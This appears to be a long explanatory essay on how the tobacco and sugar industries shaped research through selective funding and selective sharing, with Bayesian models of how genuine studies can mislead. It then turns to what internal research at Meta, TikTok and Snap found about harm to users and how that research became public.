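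Hueper was right about asbestos, but that didn't rule out smoking, because a disease can have two causes. Smokers who work with asbestos are in far more danger than people exposed to only one of them. A newspaper reader could still easily conclude that asbestos, rather than smoking, explained the rise in lung cancer.

The sugar industry was already using the same approach. By 1950 its research foundation knew that sugar damaged teeth, and its annual report gave the aim of its dental research as controlling decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake" (quoted in Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, 2015). The foundation later paid for work on a vaccine against tooth decay and on enzymes to break up plaque. Robert Hockett, who had directed the foundation's research, joined the tobacco committee's scientific staff in 1954.

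The Council had some reason to fund research on how a normal cell becomes cancerous, since nobody in the 1950s knew and the answer could help prevent cancer. Some grants also funded work on smoke itself, and the results were among those that Rodgman found so damaging in 1962. But the Frank Statement had promised more than that. A smoker in 1960 needed to know whether cigarettes cause cancer, and scientists could establish that without knowing how.

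### The lawyers' special projects

From the mid-1960s the Council also paid for "special projects", which the cigarette companies' lawyers chose, bypassing the scientific board. Applicants for ordinary grants had to persuade other scientists that a question was worth studying, whereas the lawyers wanted evidence they could use in lawsuits and congressional hearings, and scientists who would make good witnesses.

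In 1978 Robert Seligman, a research executive at Philip Morris, wrote a memo recording the views of William Shinn, a lawyer at Shook, Hardy & Bacon. Shinn thought that special projects were the best use of the Council's money. According to the memo, the Council had acted as a "front" on these projects, though sometimes reluctantly, and had occasionally refused. The reluctance suggests that the Council's staff distinguished between the two kinds of funding. Readers of a journal article could not easily have done so, since the money came through the same organisation.

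Hans Selye, the physiologist who made "stress" a medical term, received $50,000 a year for three years from the tobacco industry as a "special project". In 1969 he defended smoking before a Canadian parliamentary committee as a way of coping with stress. Selye had built his career on stress long before he took tobacco money, and the industry's lawyers helped him spread existing views that were useful to them.

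### "Doubt is our product"

A 1969 proposal for a publicity campaign at Brown & Williamson contains the best-known statement of what the companies wanted. "Doubt is our product," its author wrote, because doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and was also "the means of establishing a controversy".

The memo does not clearly show that the company was lying, though people often quote it as a confession. Its author wrote that people in the business recognised that a controversy existed, and wanted the public to recognise it too. The author also called doubt the limit of the product, since the company had no information to support a claim that cigarettes were good for people. Someone who sincerely believed that the science was unsettled could have written this. Still, the memo shows that its author saw public uncertainty as something to sell, five years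 after the Surgeon General's committee had reported. Rodgman's 1962 appraisal is much stronger evidence that people in the industry knew better.

In 1972 Fred Panzer, a vice-president of the Tobacco Institute, described the strategy the industry had followed for nearly twenty years as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He listed encouraging objective research as part of that strategy. Calls for more research suited the companies because they sounded responsible and implied that nobody yet knew whether smoking was harmful.

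### Second-hand smoke

In 1981 the epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama reported that non-smoking Japanese women married to heavy smokers had more lung cancer than those married to non-smokers. This was a new threat to the industry because the companies' courtroom argument that smokers had chosen to smoke didn't apply to people like a waitress in a smoky restaurant. Governments might also ban smoking at work to protect such people. In 1988 three of the companies set up another research body, the Center for Indoor Air Research.

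The 16 Cities Study, one of the projects on workplace exposure, compared how much smoke people breathed at home and at work. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* concludes that its sponsors designed it to prevent limits on workplace smoking, and that the study's publications never clearly disclosed how much R.J. Reynolds had shaped it. The analysis pooled workplaces that restricted smoking with those that did not. In an invented example, homes average 6 units of smoke, offices that allow smoking average 8, and offices that ban it average 0. An equal mix of the offices averages 4, so work looks less smoky than home, even though people in offices that allow smoking breathe the most smoke. Such a comparison is useless for deciding whether to ban smoking at work, even if every measurement is accurate.

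*A Good Personal Scientific Relationship* describes Philip Morris's wider plan, which relied on regional teams of "independent" experts overseen by a coordinating scientist and American lawyers. In Southeast Asia, tobacco companies paid such consultants through Covington & Burling, a Washington law firm. *A Systematic Review of Tobacco Industry Tactics in Southeast Asia* reports that the companies encouraged the consultants to seek research work from governments to gain credibility, and that the group attended at least 34 conferences between 1988 and 1990.

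Children's health was a particularly awkward subject for the industry. *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing* quotes talking points, prepared by Philip Morris, that attributed children's breathing problems to damp, infections, heredity and "even cooking with gas". Damp and infections do affect children's breathing, so the talking points again used real causes to distract from tobacco smoke.

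Philip Morris went further with a review of sudden infant death. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* reports that the review's author originally concluded that second-hand smoke was an independent risk factor, but after company executives intervened, the published version called its role less well established. Estimates of the increase in the odds of sudden infant death ranged from 1.4 to 5.1 times for second-hand smoke and from 1.7 to 12.9 times for putting babies to sleep on their fronts. These ranges overlap considerably, and a successful national campaign was already advising parents about sleeping position.

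### What the reviews concluded

Few doctors or officials have time to read every study, so they rely on review articles. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) asked why reviews of passive smoking reached such different conclusions. They collected 106 reviews, published between 1980 and 1995, from two medical databases and a set of symposium proceedings. Two trained assessors rated the quality of each article without knowing who had written it or what hypotheses were being tested. Barnes and Bero then classed authors as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they were known to have taken its money or taken part in its activities.

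| Authors | Reviews | Concluded that passive smoking is not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| With tobacco industry ties | 31 | 29 (94%) |
| Without known ties | 75 | 10 (13%) |

The gap remained when Barnes and Bero controlled for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, none of which predicted its conclusion. Three quarters of the reviews did not disclose who had funded them, so most readers could not take the affiliation into account.

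BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that authors affiliated with the tobacco industry were "88 times more likely" to find no harm, but this misinterprets an odds ratio. The odds of finding no harm were 29 to 2 for affiliated authors and 10 to 65 for the rest, a ratio of about 94, or 88 after adjustments. Affiliated authors found no harm in 94% of their reviews, compared with 13% for the rest, so they were about seven times as likely to reach that conclusion. The exact ratio is very uncertain because only two reviews in the affiliated group dissented, but chance cannot plausibly explain a gap this large.

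The table doesn't show how the gap arose. Money may have changed the authors' minds, or the companies may have sought out authors who already doubted the evidence. Research on e-cigarettes shows a similar gap, which could also have arisen either way. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* (Gannon, Bach and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of 94 publications in which 95.1% of the studies without financial conflicts found potential harm, compared with 7.7% of those funded by the tobacco industry.

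### The Science for Profit Model

Legg and colleagues set out to classify the methods that companies use to influence science. They gathered 68 articles, books and reports on eight industries, coded the text line by line, and grouped what they found into five broad strategies, 19 narrower ones and 64 specific practices. These are the five, in simpler words, with examples from tobacco:

| Strategy | Example |
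|---|---|
| Influence which studies scientists do and publish | Paying for work on "nervous tension"; closing DeNoble's laboratory |
| Influence how people interpret the evidence | Campaigning for rules of proof that the evidence on second-hand smoke could not meet |
| Influence which findings reach people | Sending favourable studies to doctors; keeping damaging ones where plaintiffs could not get them |
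| Influence how governments use science | Building a coalition of companies to seek changes in how the European Union made policy |
| Make the industry look trustworthy | Obscuring R.J. Reynolds's part in the 16 Cities Study |

The tobacco industry promoted rules of proof that sounded scientific. Through campaigns for "sound science" and "good epidemiology", it urged regulators to disregard any relative risk of two or less. Relative risk is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. Second-hand smoke has a relative risk of about 1.2 for lung cancer and 1.3 for heart disease, so regulators following this rule would have disregarded both risks.

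The threshold of two has a statistical basis. Among exposed people who fall ill, the share who would otherwise have stayed well is roughly (RR − 1) ÷ RR, where RR is the relative risk. That share is 50% when the relative risk is two and 23% when it is 1.3. An individual plaintiff who must prove that smoke "more likely than not" caused an illness may therefore need a relative risk above two. A small relative risk is also more likely to have another explanation, for example if people who live with smokers eat worse.

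But a government deciding whether to protect millions of people must consider how many extra deaths an exposure could cause. If 100 in every 1,000 unexposed people would die of heart disease, a relative risk of 1.3 means that 130 in every 1,000 exposed people would, and 30 extra deaths per 1,000 is a large number. The sensible response to a small relative risk is to check carefully for other explanations, but the proposed rule would have made checking pointless.

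Companies also changed their standards of evidence depending on the results. Legg and colleagues quote two critics who observed that companies demand animal studies when a substance causes cancer in people but not in animals, and human studies when it causes cancer in animals. The Frank Statement had cast doubt on both kinds of evidence.

Legg and colleagues found evidence that the tobacco industry had used all 19 narrower strategies in their model, and that the gambling industry had used 10. These counts don't show which industry was more manipulative, because lawsuits exposed tobacco's files and researchers have spent decades reading them. Legg and colleagues warn that a blank in their table means only that they found no evidence. Their model also lists methods without measuring how well each one works. Researchers have since used it to examine the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which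 Philip Morris International funded, and *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* calls for testing the model on further cases.

*The disinformation playbook* (Reed, Hendlin and colleagues, 2021) has a shorter list of five tactics: faking science, manufacturing uncertainty, harassing scientists, buying credibility and manipulating officials. The list is easier to remember, but it groups hiding an unfavourable result with doing a bad study, under "faking science". It is possible to mislead people without faking anything, as simple arithmetic shows.

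### How honest studies can mislead

Suppose a new treatment works 60% of the time, but doctors think the rate could be either 60% or 40%. A company sells an older treatment that works half the time, so it wants doctors to believe the lower figure.

Suppose thirty research groups each try a new treatment with a 60% success rate on ten patients. By chance, about five of the studies (17%) will have four or fewer successes and so wrongly suggest that the treatment fails more often than it works. About six will have exactly five successes, which favours neither conclusion, and about nineteen will correctly suggest that it works more often than it fails.

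Bayes' rule gives the rational way to change one's mind as results come in. A success is 1.5 times as likely if the true rate is 60% as it is if the rate is 40% (0.6 ÷ 0.4), and a failure is 1.5 times as likely the other way round. So for each study:

new odds = old odds × 1.5^(successes − failures)

Each success multiplies the odds in favor of the better treatment by 1.5 (60% against 40%), and each failure divides them by 1.5. Suppose the company sends a doctor only the five misleading studies, which had 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3 successes, about average for misleading studies. The doctor starts out undecided, at 50%. The first study, with four successes and six failures, multiplies the odds by 1.5⁻², or 4/9, so the doctor's belief in the better treatment falls to 31%. The next two studies lower it to 16% and then 8%, and the two with three successes lower it to 1.7% and then 0.3%. The doctor has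 read only genuine studies and made no arithmetic error, but is now almost certain of something false.

A colleague who reads all thirty studies will typically see 180 successes and 120 failures. The odds are then 1.5⁶⁰, or about 37 billion to one, in favour of the truth. That total includes the five misleading studies, but the others outweigh them.

Larger studies would have given the company far fewer misleading results to use. A study of 100 patients has a misleading result, meaning 49 or fewer successes, less than 2% of the time. If researchers had put the same 300 patients into three studies of 100, the chance of even one misleading result would have been only about 5%.

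### A model of selective sharing

In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) built a computer model of how industry can mislead people by promoting only the research that suits it. They call this "selective sharing" when outside scientists did the studies, and "biased production" when a company runs its own studies and publishes only the convenient ones. The tobacco committee used selective sharing from the start. In 1954 it sent a pamphlet of favourable research, *A Scientific Perspective on the Cigarette Controversy*, to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers.

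In the model, scientists compare a familiar option, known to succeed half the time, with a new one that is in fact slightly better. Each scientist tests whichever option seems better, shares the results with some or all of the others, and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policymakers do no research but listen to some of the scientists, and they initially give the new option less than an even chance of being better. A propagandist sees every result and shows the policymakers only those that make the new option look worse.

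In many runs the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the falsehood. Without the propagandist, the policymakers lagged only slightly behind the scientists. Weatherall and colleagues describe what happens on average as a tug of war:

new belief = old belief × pull of the scientists × pull of the propagandist

The scientists' pull is always greater than one, and the propagandist's is always less than one. In the doctor example, a typical honest study has six successes and four failures, so seven such studies would exactly cancel the company's five. A doctor who read fewer than seven would still end up leaning toward the wrong conclusion.

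Policymakers did better when they consulted more scientists, when the new option was much better than the old one, and when each study was large. But a bigger scientific community could make things worse. If a policymaker listens to ten scientists and the field grows from 20 to 200, they still hear from only ten. Meanwhile, the number of misleading ten-patient studies in each round rises from about three to about 33, and the propagandist can use them all. A long scientific debate also helps whichever side has more influence on the policymaker, so when that side is the propagandist, it is better for scientists to agree quickly.

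Companies can also run their own studies, and in the model they do best by splitting their research into the smallest possible pieces. If a treatment works 60% of the time, a company could run 1,000 studies of one patient each, publish only the 400 or so failures, and make the treatment appear never to work. No real journal would accept one-patient studies, but running many small studies still gives the company an advantage. Sharing other scientists' work costs even less, and readers are less likely to discount it because those scientists have no connection with the company.

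Journalists can have a similar effect without meaning to. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a reporter who, in each round, passed on one result for each side. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but more slowly than if the reporter had picked two results at random. For much of the tobacco dispute, the federal Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to give balanced coverage of controversial issues, and some historians argue that the industry used it to get its science on air. Newspapers had no such duty, but Kennedy and Bero (1999) found that 62% of 272 newspaper and magazine articles on passive smoking research called the research controversial.

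The policymakers in the model are more gullible than they need to be. They treat every result alike, whoever sends it, and never consider what the sender left out. A doctor who knew that the company had searched thirty studies and found only five with four or fewer successes could work out that about nineteen should have come out that badly if the treatment worked only 40% of the time. Finding just five is strong evidence for 60%, at odds of about a million to one. Much of the damage therefore comes from not knowing how many studies there were, and a public register of all studies would help even if the company still chose which to publicise.

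Other simplifications matter less. In the basic version of the model, a policymaker may count the same study twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed this double counting, the propagandist became weaker but the pattern was similar. They also left out runs in which the scientists themselves settled on the wrong answer, but these made up at most a tenth of the total.

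Weatherall and colleagues accept that a model cannot show that the strategy delayed action on smoking. Change might have been slow anyway, because smoking was part of everyday life, including for doctors and legislators, and the companies gave money to politicians. The model is also hard to apply to cigarettes, because selective sharing works best when both the effect and the studies are small. Heavy smokers had at least ten times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and by the mid-1950s researchers were following tens of thousands of people.

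Tobacco companies still had real studies to share that found no link between tobacco and cancer. An essay in Zócalo Public Square mentions dozens of good ones, among hundreds that did find a link. But doubt about lung cancer in smokers probably came more from the companies' distractions, and from people's wish to believe them, than from misleading data. Selective sharing explains doubt about second-hand smoke much better, because relative risks of 1.2 and 1.3 are small enough that many honest studies find no effect.

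### Funding the right researchers

A company can also influence which studies exist without asking any scientist to change what they write. Holman and Bruner (2017) call this "industrial selection" in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, and their main example is a class of heart drugs.

In the 1970s doctors knew that an irregular heartbeat came before most fatal heart attacks, so they hoped drugs to steady the heartbeat would save lives. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard judged the drugs by whether patients survived, which took years. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle, checked whether the heartbeat became steadier, which took days or weeks. The drugs did steady the heartbeat, so drug companies funded the researchers who used the quick test. Those researchers published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government panels, and their method became standard.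 When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous tests, the companies cancelled his contracts.

In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs increased deaths. By one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands. A rule against bribing scientists would have made no difference, because Morganroth had held the same views before taking industry money, and several industry-funded researchers helped to lead the trial that exposed the danger.

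Industry money may have influenced these researchers without their noticing. To exclude that possibility, Holman and Bruner built a model in which funding does not change what scientists believe or how they work. Twenty simulated scientists compare a drug that succeeds 45% of the time with no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time. Their methods differ, and some make the drug look better than it is. A company funds any scientist whose method exaggerates the drug's success by more than a set margin, and the money pays for extra trials.

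The extra trials still do damage in two ways. They immediately give the funded scientists more influence over their colleagues' beliefs. They also help spread the method that favors the company, because scientists sometimes leave and newcomers learn their methods from the more productive laboratories. The more money the company gave, the less likely the community was to settle on the right answer. Funding had no such effect when every scientist used the same method, because the company then had no methods to choose between.

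A simulated public agency made matters worse when it funded the most productive scientists, because many of them were productive thanks to the company. The agency improved matters only when it ignored industry-funded trials in deciding whom to support. That would be hard in practice, since it means disregarding part of an applicant's published work.

The simulated scientists in Holman and Bruner's model never compare their methods or ask which is best, but real cardiologists eventually did, and they settled the question with a trial. The model is therefore a better guide to how a bad method spreads than to how long it lasts. Newcomers in the model also copy whoever runs the most trials, which seems broadly right for large laboratories but leaves out scientists who make their name by proving their elders wrong.

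The sugar industry also funded research in the 1960s, paying Harvard doctors for a review that blamed fat for heart disease and played down sugar. When the payments became public in 2016, many people saw a conspiracy. Two historians replied that the doctors had blamed fat before they took the money, and that the leading critic of sugar had himself taken money from the dairy and egg industries. The essay in Zócalo Public Square accepts that the doctors were sincere but points out that a company can still shift a debate by paying people who already agree with it.

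The Council for Tobacco Research only partly fits this account. Selye and Little had ideas that suited the industry before it paid them, and the people whose reviews Barnes and Bero collected may have had such ideas too. But most of the Council's ordinary grant-holders did not share the companies' public doubts. K. Michael Cummings and colleagues surveyed scientists whom the Council was funding in 1989 and found that the great majority believed smoking to be an addiction that causes serious and often fatal diseases. Funding these scientists posed little risk to the industry because most of the grants were for research on other subjects. A geneticist could be sure that cigarettes cause cancer and still spend years on Council money without publishing anything about the dangers of smoking.

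## What did social media companies' own research find, and what became of it?

The Council for Tobacco Research spent most of its money on subjects other than the effects of cigarettes on smokers. Meta's employees studied much more directly whether Facebook and Instagram were bad for people. They could survey tens of thousands of users and match the answers to logs of what each person did on the site.

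How much outsiders can learn from this research depends on how it became public. A full paper or slide deck lets readers check the questions, the sample and the caveats. A plaintiffs' brief quotes only the passages the lawyers chose. Former employees who testify under oath can be punished for lying, but they may not know why a manager acted. An allegation in a complaint is weaker evidence than any of these until someone produces the document behind it.

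| Research | Best public evidence |
|---|---|
| Facebook's survey on problematic use, 2018 | Full paper, which the researchers published in 2019 |
| Facebook's proposal to audit addictive features, 2018 | Partly unsealed documents |
| Instagram's research on teenagers, 2019 | Two full slide decks, which Meta published after a leak |
| Project Mercury, 2019–20 | Excerpts in a plaintiffs' brief |
| Project MYST, 2023 | Excerpts in the same brief, and reports of a trial |
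| Meta's research on harm in virtual reality, from 2022 | Former employees' testimony and sworn declarations |
| TikTok's test of its time-limit tool | Allegations in a complaint by Kentucky |
| Snap's and YouTube's research on their users | Quotations from partly unsealed documents |

### The 2018 survey

In May 2018, three Facebook researchers surveyed 20,505 American users, recruited through an advertisement on the site, to learn how many felt that their use of Facebook had become a problem. They compared the answers with four weeks of activity logs. In *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use*, Cheng, Burke and Davis (2019) counted someone as having "problematic use" only if the person reported serious harm to sleep, relationships, work or life in general, and also reported either very little control over time spent on Facebook or strong worry about missing posts.

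By this test, 3.1% of American users had a problem, and people under 25 were almost twice as likely to have one as other age groups. Affected users spent 21.6% more time on Facebook than similar users without a problem and sent 62.7% more messages. But they spent a smaller share of their time in the News Feed, which does not fit the popular picture of endless scrolling. They also rated their time on the site as more valuable. The researchers could not tell whether any of these habits caused the problem.

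Facebook let the researchers publish all of these findings at an academic conference in May 2019, whereas Philip Morris had blocked publication of DeNoble's nicotine experiments on rats. The Facebook researchers recommended making it easier to mute notifications, especially at bedtime, and wrote that their work had informed the company's new time-management tools.

The dispute is over what the paper left out. Plaintiffs allege that the same survey found some level of addiction in 58% of users, mild in 55% and severe in 3.1%, according to *Meta's Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm* (2025), a summary of the court filings by the campaign group The Tech Oversight Project. The published results include no mild category. Cheng and colleagues called 3.1% an "upper bound", but only relative to stricter definitions. Someone who "sometimes" lost sleep over Facebook and had "a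 little control" would not have been included in that figure. The estimate could also be too low because the survey missed anyone who had already quit. If the researchers had counted the milder cases, leaving them out was selective sharing. "Addiction" is still the wrong word for the 58%, and the paper avoided it because there are no agreed criteria for diagnosing an addiction to Facebook.

Facebook later ran a second survey with a wider definition, which included feeling guilty about one's use, and got a higher figure. *The Wall Street Journal* reported on it in 2021. In *The WSJ Report Ignores Our Approach to Well-Being Research* (2021), Raychoudhury, Meta's head of research, replied that the company had widened the definition on purpose so that it could help more people. In notes added to the study, *Measurement Strategy for Problematic Use* (2021), Meta warned that questions such as "How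 often do you find it difficult to manage" your time on Facebook assume a difficulty and may inflate the result. This criticism is fair, but it also applies to the published survey, which asked people how often they got less sleep than they wanted because of Facebook.

### The audit that never happened

In the autumn of 2018, Facebook employees proposed a public audit of features that might encourage compulsive use, such as video autoplay, counts of new likes and endless scroll. They suspected these features "promote frequent, automatic, undesired behaviors" and could leave people feeling dependent on checking Facebook. They wanted to involve outside experts such as Tristan Harris, a former Google ethicist who had become a prominent critic of the industry. A court released the documents in February 2026, and Duffy reported on them for CNN in *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying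 whether features were 'addictive,' documents show*.

The employees had mixed motives. They thought the audit could improve users' well-being. A companion document listed public relations benefits, including a chance to "preempt any regulations" and to answer the charge that Facebook was "sprinkling behavioral cocaine" over its products. It also listed a possible loss of engagement as a risk. Some employees worried that Harris would recommend changes that the product teams would refuse to make.

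Facebook never carried out the audit. A Meta spokesperson, Liza Crenshaw, told CNN that the company had done other research on the subject, which led to parental controls and safer default settings for teenagers. There was therefore no audit result to suppress, and the proposal is evidence only of what the researchers suspected. But it does show that they had a specific idea about which features caused trouble, which the company could have tested at little risk to users by switching off autoplay for some of them.

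### "One in three teen girls"

The most quoted line in the Facebook Files is the headline of a 2019 slide about Instagram: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The figure came from a survey of 22,410 users. The researchers asked people whether they had struggled with each of a dozen issues, such as loneliness, anxiety or body image. They asked only those who said yes to an issue whether Instagram made it better, made it worse or did neither.

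The figure describes only girls who already had body image issues. About 32% of them said that Instagram made things worse, 22% said better and 45.5% said it made no difference. If half of all girls had such issues (an invented figure), one in three of them would be one in six of all girls. Raychoudhury (2021) rightly made this correction in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*. The *Journal* had mentioned in passing that the slide was about girls "who experience the issues", but many people who repeated the line left that out. The school districts suing Meta still quoted it without the qualification in November 2025.

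Raychoudhury also pointed out that on the other eleven issues, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it hurt. For loneliness, 51% said it made things better and 13% said worse, and for anxiety the figures were 40% and 12%. Another slide, reporting that teenagers blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression, came from focus groups of only 40 people, all chosen because they were struggling with something. Among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% in Britain and 6% in America traced them to Instagram. They made up about 1% of the 2,605 teenagers surveyed, or roughly 26 people.

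These corrections make the research much less alarming, but not reassuring. Raychoudhury stressed that the survey could not measure cause and effect. If girls cannot reliably tell whether Instagram made their body image worse, their reports that it made them less lonely are also unreliable, yet Meta offered such reports as evidence that Instagram helps. The survey is decent evidence that a substantial minority of girls with body image problems believed Instagram was adding to them, and that belief alone gave the company a good reason to investigate.

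Meta published the slides only after Haugen had leaked them. On 29 September 2021 it released two full decks with a note on each slide, many of them explaining why the slide overstated its findings. Outside academics could then study the decks, and Fitton, Read and Thompson (2022) analysed one of them in *Understanding Instagram's Deep Dive into Teen Mental Health*. The notes infuriated some of the researchers behind the slides. "They're absolutely throwing us under the bus," one of them wrote, according to the school districts' brief, *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). Another employee accepted that Meta had to contest the causal claim in public, but asked why it was so hard, inside the company, "to take responsibility for shitty experiences that users have".

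### Project Mercury

A deactivation experiment can come much closer than an opinion survey to showing how Instagram or Facebook affects people. This was the purpose of Project Mercury, the month-long study with Nielsen that prompted an employee to compare silence about bad results with the silence of tobacco companies. Meta's researchers planned to combine surveys with logs from the apps and from people's phones. They called the plan "one of our first causal approaches" and rated its design well above those of the outside studies they had read.

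The study never got beyond week-long pilot tests. By September 2020, these had found that people who stopped using Facebook reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison of themselves with others. Meta then stopped the project, saying that the "existing media narrative" about the company had biased people's answers. Nick Clegg, then its head of global public policy, questioned whether Meta could attribute the whole effect to "media conditioning/perception". Another employee wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison", which was only one of the four results.

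All of this comes from excerpts in the school districts' brief, which do not give the number of participants or the size of the effects. Early news reports also went further than the brief. A Reuters story, carried by KSL as *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, court filings allege*, said that staff assured Clegg the conclusions were valid and that the research covered both Facebook and Instagram. A later version, Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), no longer mentioned Clegg in that sentence and described the research as covering only Facebook. The month-long study would have covered Instagram, but the pilot result that plaintiffs quote is about Facebook.

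Meta's objection, that people who expect to feel better may report that they do, is serious. A drug trial can give the comparison group a placebo so that nobody knows who is getting the drug, but people who quit Facebook for a study know that they have quit.

But participants' expectations were as much a problem in 2019, when the researchers designed the study, as in 2020, when they had a result. The researchers could have asked people beforehand what they expected, then checked whether only those who expected to improve did so. They could also have relied more on measures that expectations affect less, such as sleep recorded by a phone. Even a flawed month-long trial would have been better evidence than the opinion surveys Meta used a year later to argue that Instagram was good for lonely girls.

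The timing also casts doubt on one of Meta's public statements. In December 2020 the company answered written questions from the Senate, including whether Facebook could determine if heavier use among teenage girls correlated with signs of depression. Meta answered "No," and gave the same answer about anxiety. The plaintiffs call this a lie. Mercury alone does not prove it, since the excerpts do not mention teenage girls and the pilot tested a week's break rather than heavier use. The 2018 survey is stronger evidence against Meta's answer. Meta's researchers had already matched thousands of people's answers about sleep and relationships to logs of their activity, and they could have asked teenage girls about depression in the same way. Meta may not have checked for a correlation, but it told the Senate that it was unable to.

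### Project MYST

By 2023 Meta's researchers had become wary of leaks. One wrote of that year's main study of teenagers, Meta and Youth Social Emotional Trends, "I really prefer not to have a cute acronym (MYST)," because an acronym would make it sound "more interesting when/if it leaks". According to one document, the study began only after a "senior leadership-level legal escalation". Lawyers had evidently argued about it, but in this case the research went ahead.

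MYST, an internal Meta study in which the University of Chicago took part, followed American teenagers through a school year. The brief puts the sample at 4,000 teenagers, whereas ContentGrip's *Meta's internal study suggests parental controls don't curb teen social media overuse* gives 1,000 teenagers and their parents. The researchers measured attentiveness, which meant using the app deliberately rather than out of habit, and capability, which meant feeling able to control one's use. On Instagram, 37% of the teenagers had low attentiveness and 28%, a large share, had trouble with capability. Neither result is a diagnosis of addiction, since most people do some things on their phones without thinking.

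The finding that got most attention was that neither measure was associated with how closely parents supervised their children's use of social media. When the study came up at the Los Angeles trial in 2026, Geo News' *Parental control ineffective to curb kids' social media addiction* and reports from other outlets concluded that parental controls do not work. The study cannot show that, because parents may supervise most closely the children who are already struggling, which would hide any benefit. Teenagers who had been through stressful events were also more likely to have trouble moderating their use, which suggests that the app was not the only influence.

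According to the plaintiffs, Meta has never released the results of this study, the only large one on the question that the company is known to have done. Meta has kept recommending supervision tools to parents, who might have wanted to know the results. A second survey in 2023, of 30,000 teenagers and 30,000 adults in twelve countries, gave similar results. Nearly 40% of young Instagram users had low attentiveness and 20% had low capability, and both groups reported more interference with work, school or relationships. The plaintiffs say that Meta kept this survey private too.

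### Virtual reality

On 9 September 2025 two former Meta researchers told a Senate subcommittee that lawyers had taken control of sensitive research after Haugen's leak. Cayce Savage studied children's safety on Meta's virtual reality headsets, and Jason Sattizahn led research on harm to the headsets' users. They and four other current or former employees had given Congress sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents.

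*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) describes a survey in which 44% of Meta headset users reported some harm in the previous three weeks. That figure includes rudeness, which 39% reported, but 14% reported physical sexual advances. Among women, 23% had experienced verbal sexual advances, compared with 9% of men. Sattizahn says managers then told him to present the harm as an industry-wide problem, although the data came from Meta's users. He says they also removed questions about emotional harm from later surveys because the answers would be "too risky" to know.

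In 2022, eight years after buying the headset business, Meta hired Cayce Savage as its first researcher on whether its VR software was safe for children. Savage told senators that bullying, sexual assault and requests for nude photographs were not uncommon for children in Meta's virtual worlds (*Statement of Cayce Savage*, 2025). "I wish I could tell you what percentage of children" experience these things, Savage said, but Meta had not allowed the research. Each researcher had an assigned lawyer, and Savage doubted that reports from the first half of 2022 could have been published internally even a year later.

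The most serious accusation concerns an interview in Germany in which a teenage boy said that strangers in virtual reality had sexually propositioned him and a younger sibling. According to PBS (2025), summarising an article in *The Washington Post*, Sattizahn's supervisor ordered the recording deleted, and the final report omitted the specific allegations. Meta replied that privacy law requires companies to delete information about children under 13 collected without verifiable parental consent. Sattizahn countered in written answers to the committee, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), that the team had not interviewed the younger child or recorded anything identifying, and that the mother had consented.

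Meta may have a better legal argument about the recording than Sattizahn allows, because European privacy law also protects identifiable people whom others talk about. But a report could have described the incident without identifying anyone, so privacy law doesn't explain why the final version left it out.

Meta said the accusations were "nonsense" and based on selectively leaked documents. According to Fox News, the company said it had approved nearly 180 studies related to its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety, and had never had a blanket ban on research with young people. Sattizahn answered that nobody had alleged a blanket ban and that the six whistleblowers had done many of those studies themselves. The number of approved studies is little evidence of which questions Meta removed from them.

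Meta denied that lawyers edit results, but Sattizahn wrote that they had edited nearly all his reports after Haugen's disclosures. Comparing drafts from before and after legal review could settle this. Several people who were there have given consistent accounts, which are stronger evidence than one person's memory but weaker than the drafts would be.

### TikTok, Snap and YouTube

Much less is public about the other companies, and some of it became public by accident. Kentucky sued TikTok over child safety in October 2024 but failed to black out several passages in the public version of its complaint, which the reporter Bobby Allyn (2024) called "a huge mistake" on NPR. A court sealed the complaint after Kentucky Public Radio revealed some of its contents, according to Salon (2024).

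The passages describe TikTok's test of a tool that prompted teenagers to stop after 60 minutes a day. Average use fell 1.4%, from 108.5 minutes to 107. Kentucky alleges that TikTok judged the tool by three measures, the first of which was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media ...". None measured whether teenagers spent less time on the app. TikTok also planned to "revisit the design" if the tool cut teenagers' use by more than 10%, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. A 10% cut would have left average use at about 98 minutes, still far above the tool's 60-minute limit.

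If the quotations are accurate, TikTok's time limit was closer to tobacco marketing than most of what Meta did. Cigarette companies advertised filters as protecting health when they mainly reassured smokers. TikTok could defend its 10% threshold as a routine check on an unexpectedly large change, but it is harder to find an innocent reason for leaving time spent off the list of goals for a time limit. Kentucky also alleged that a teenager could become addicted to TikTok in 35 minutes, which is hard to take literally because addiction is a pattern of behaviour over time.

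Documents from all four companies became partly public on 20 January 2026 in the school districts' case. The Tech Oversight Project's *Unsealed Court Documents Show Teen Addiction Was Big Tech's "Top Priority"* (2026) lists them with short quotations. In a September 2021 strategy document, a TikTok employee wrote that "compulsive usage on TikTok is rampant" and that users needed better tools to manage it. According to a 2017 Snap slide, 64% of Snapchat users aged 13 to 21 used the app during school.

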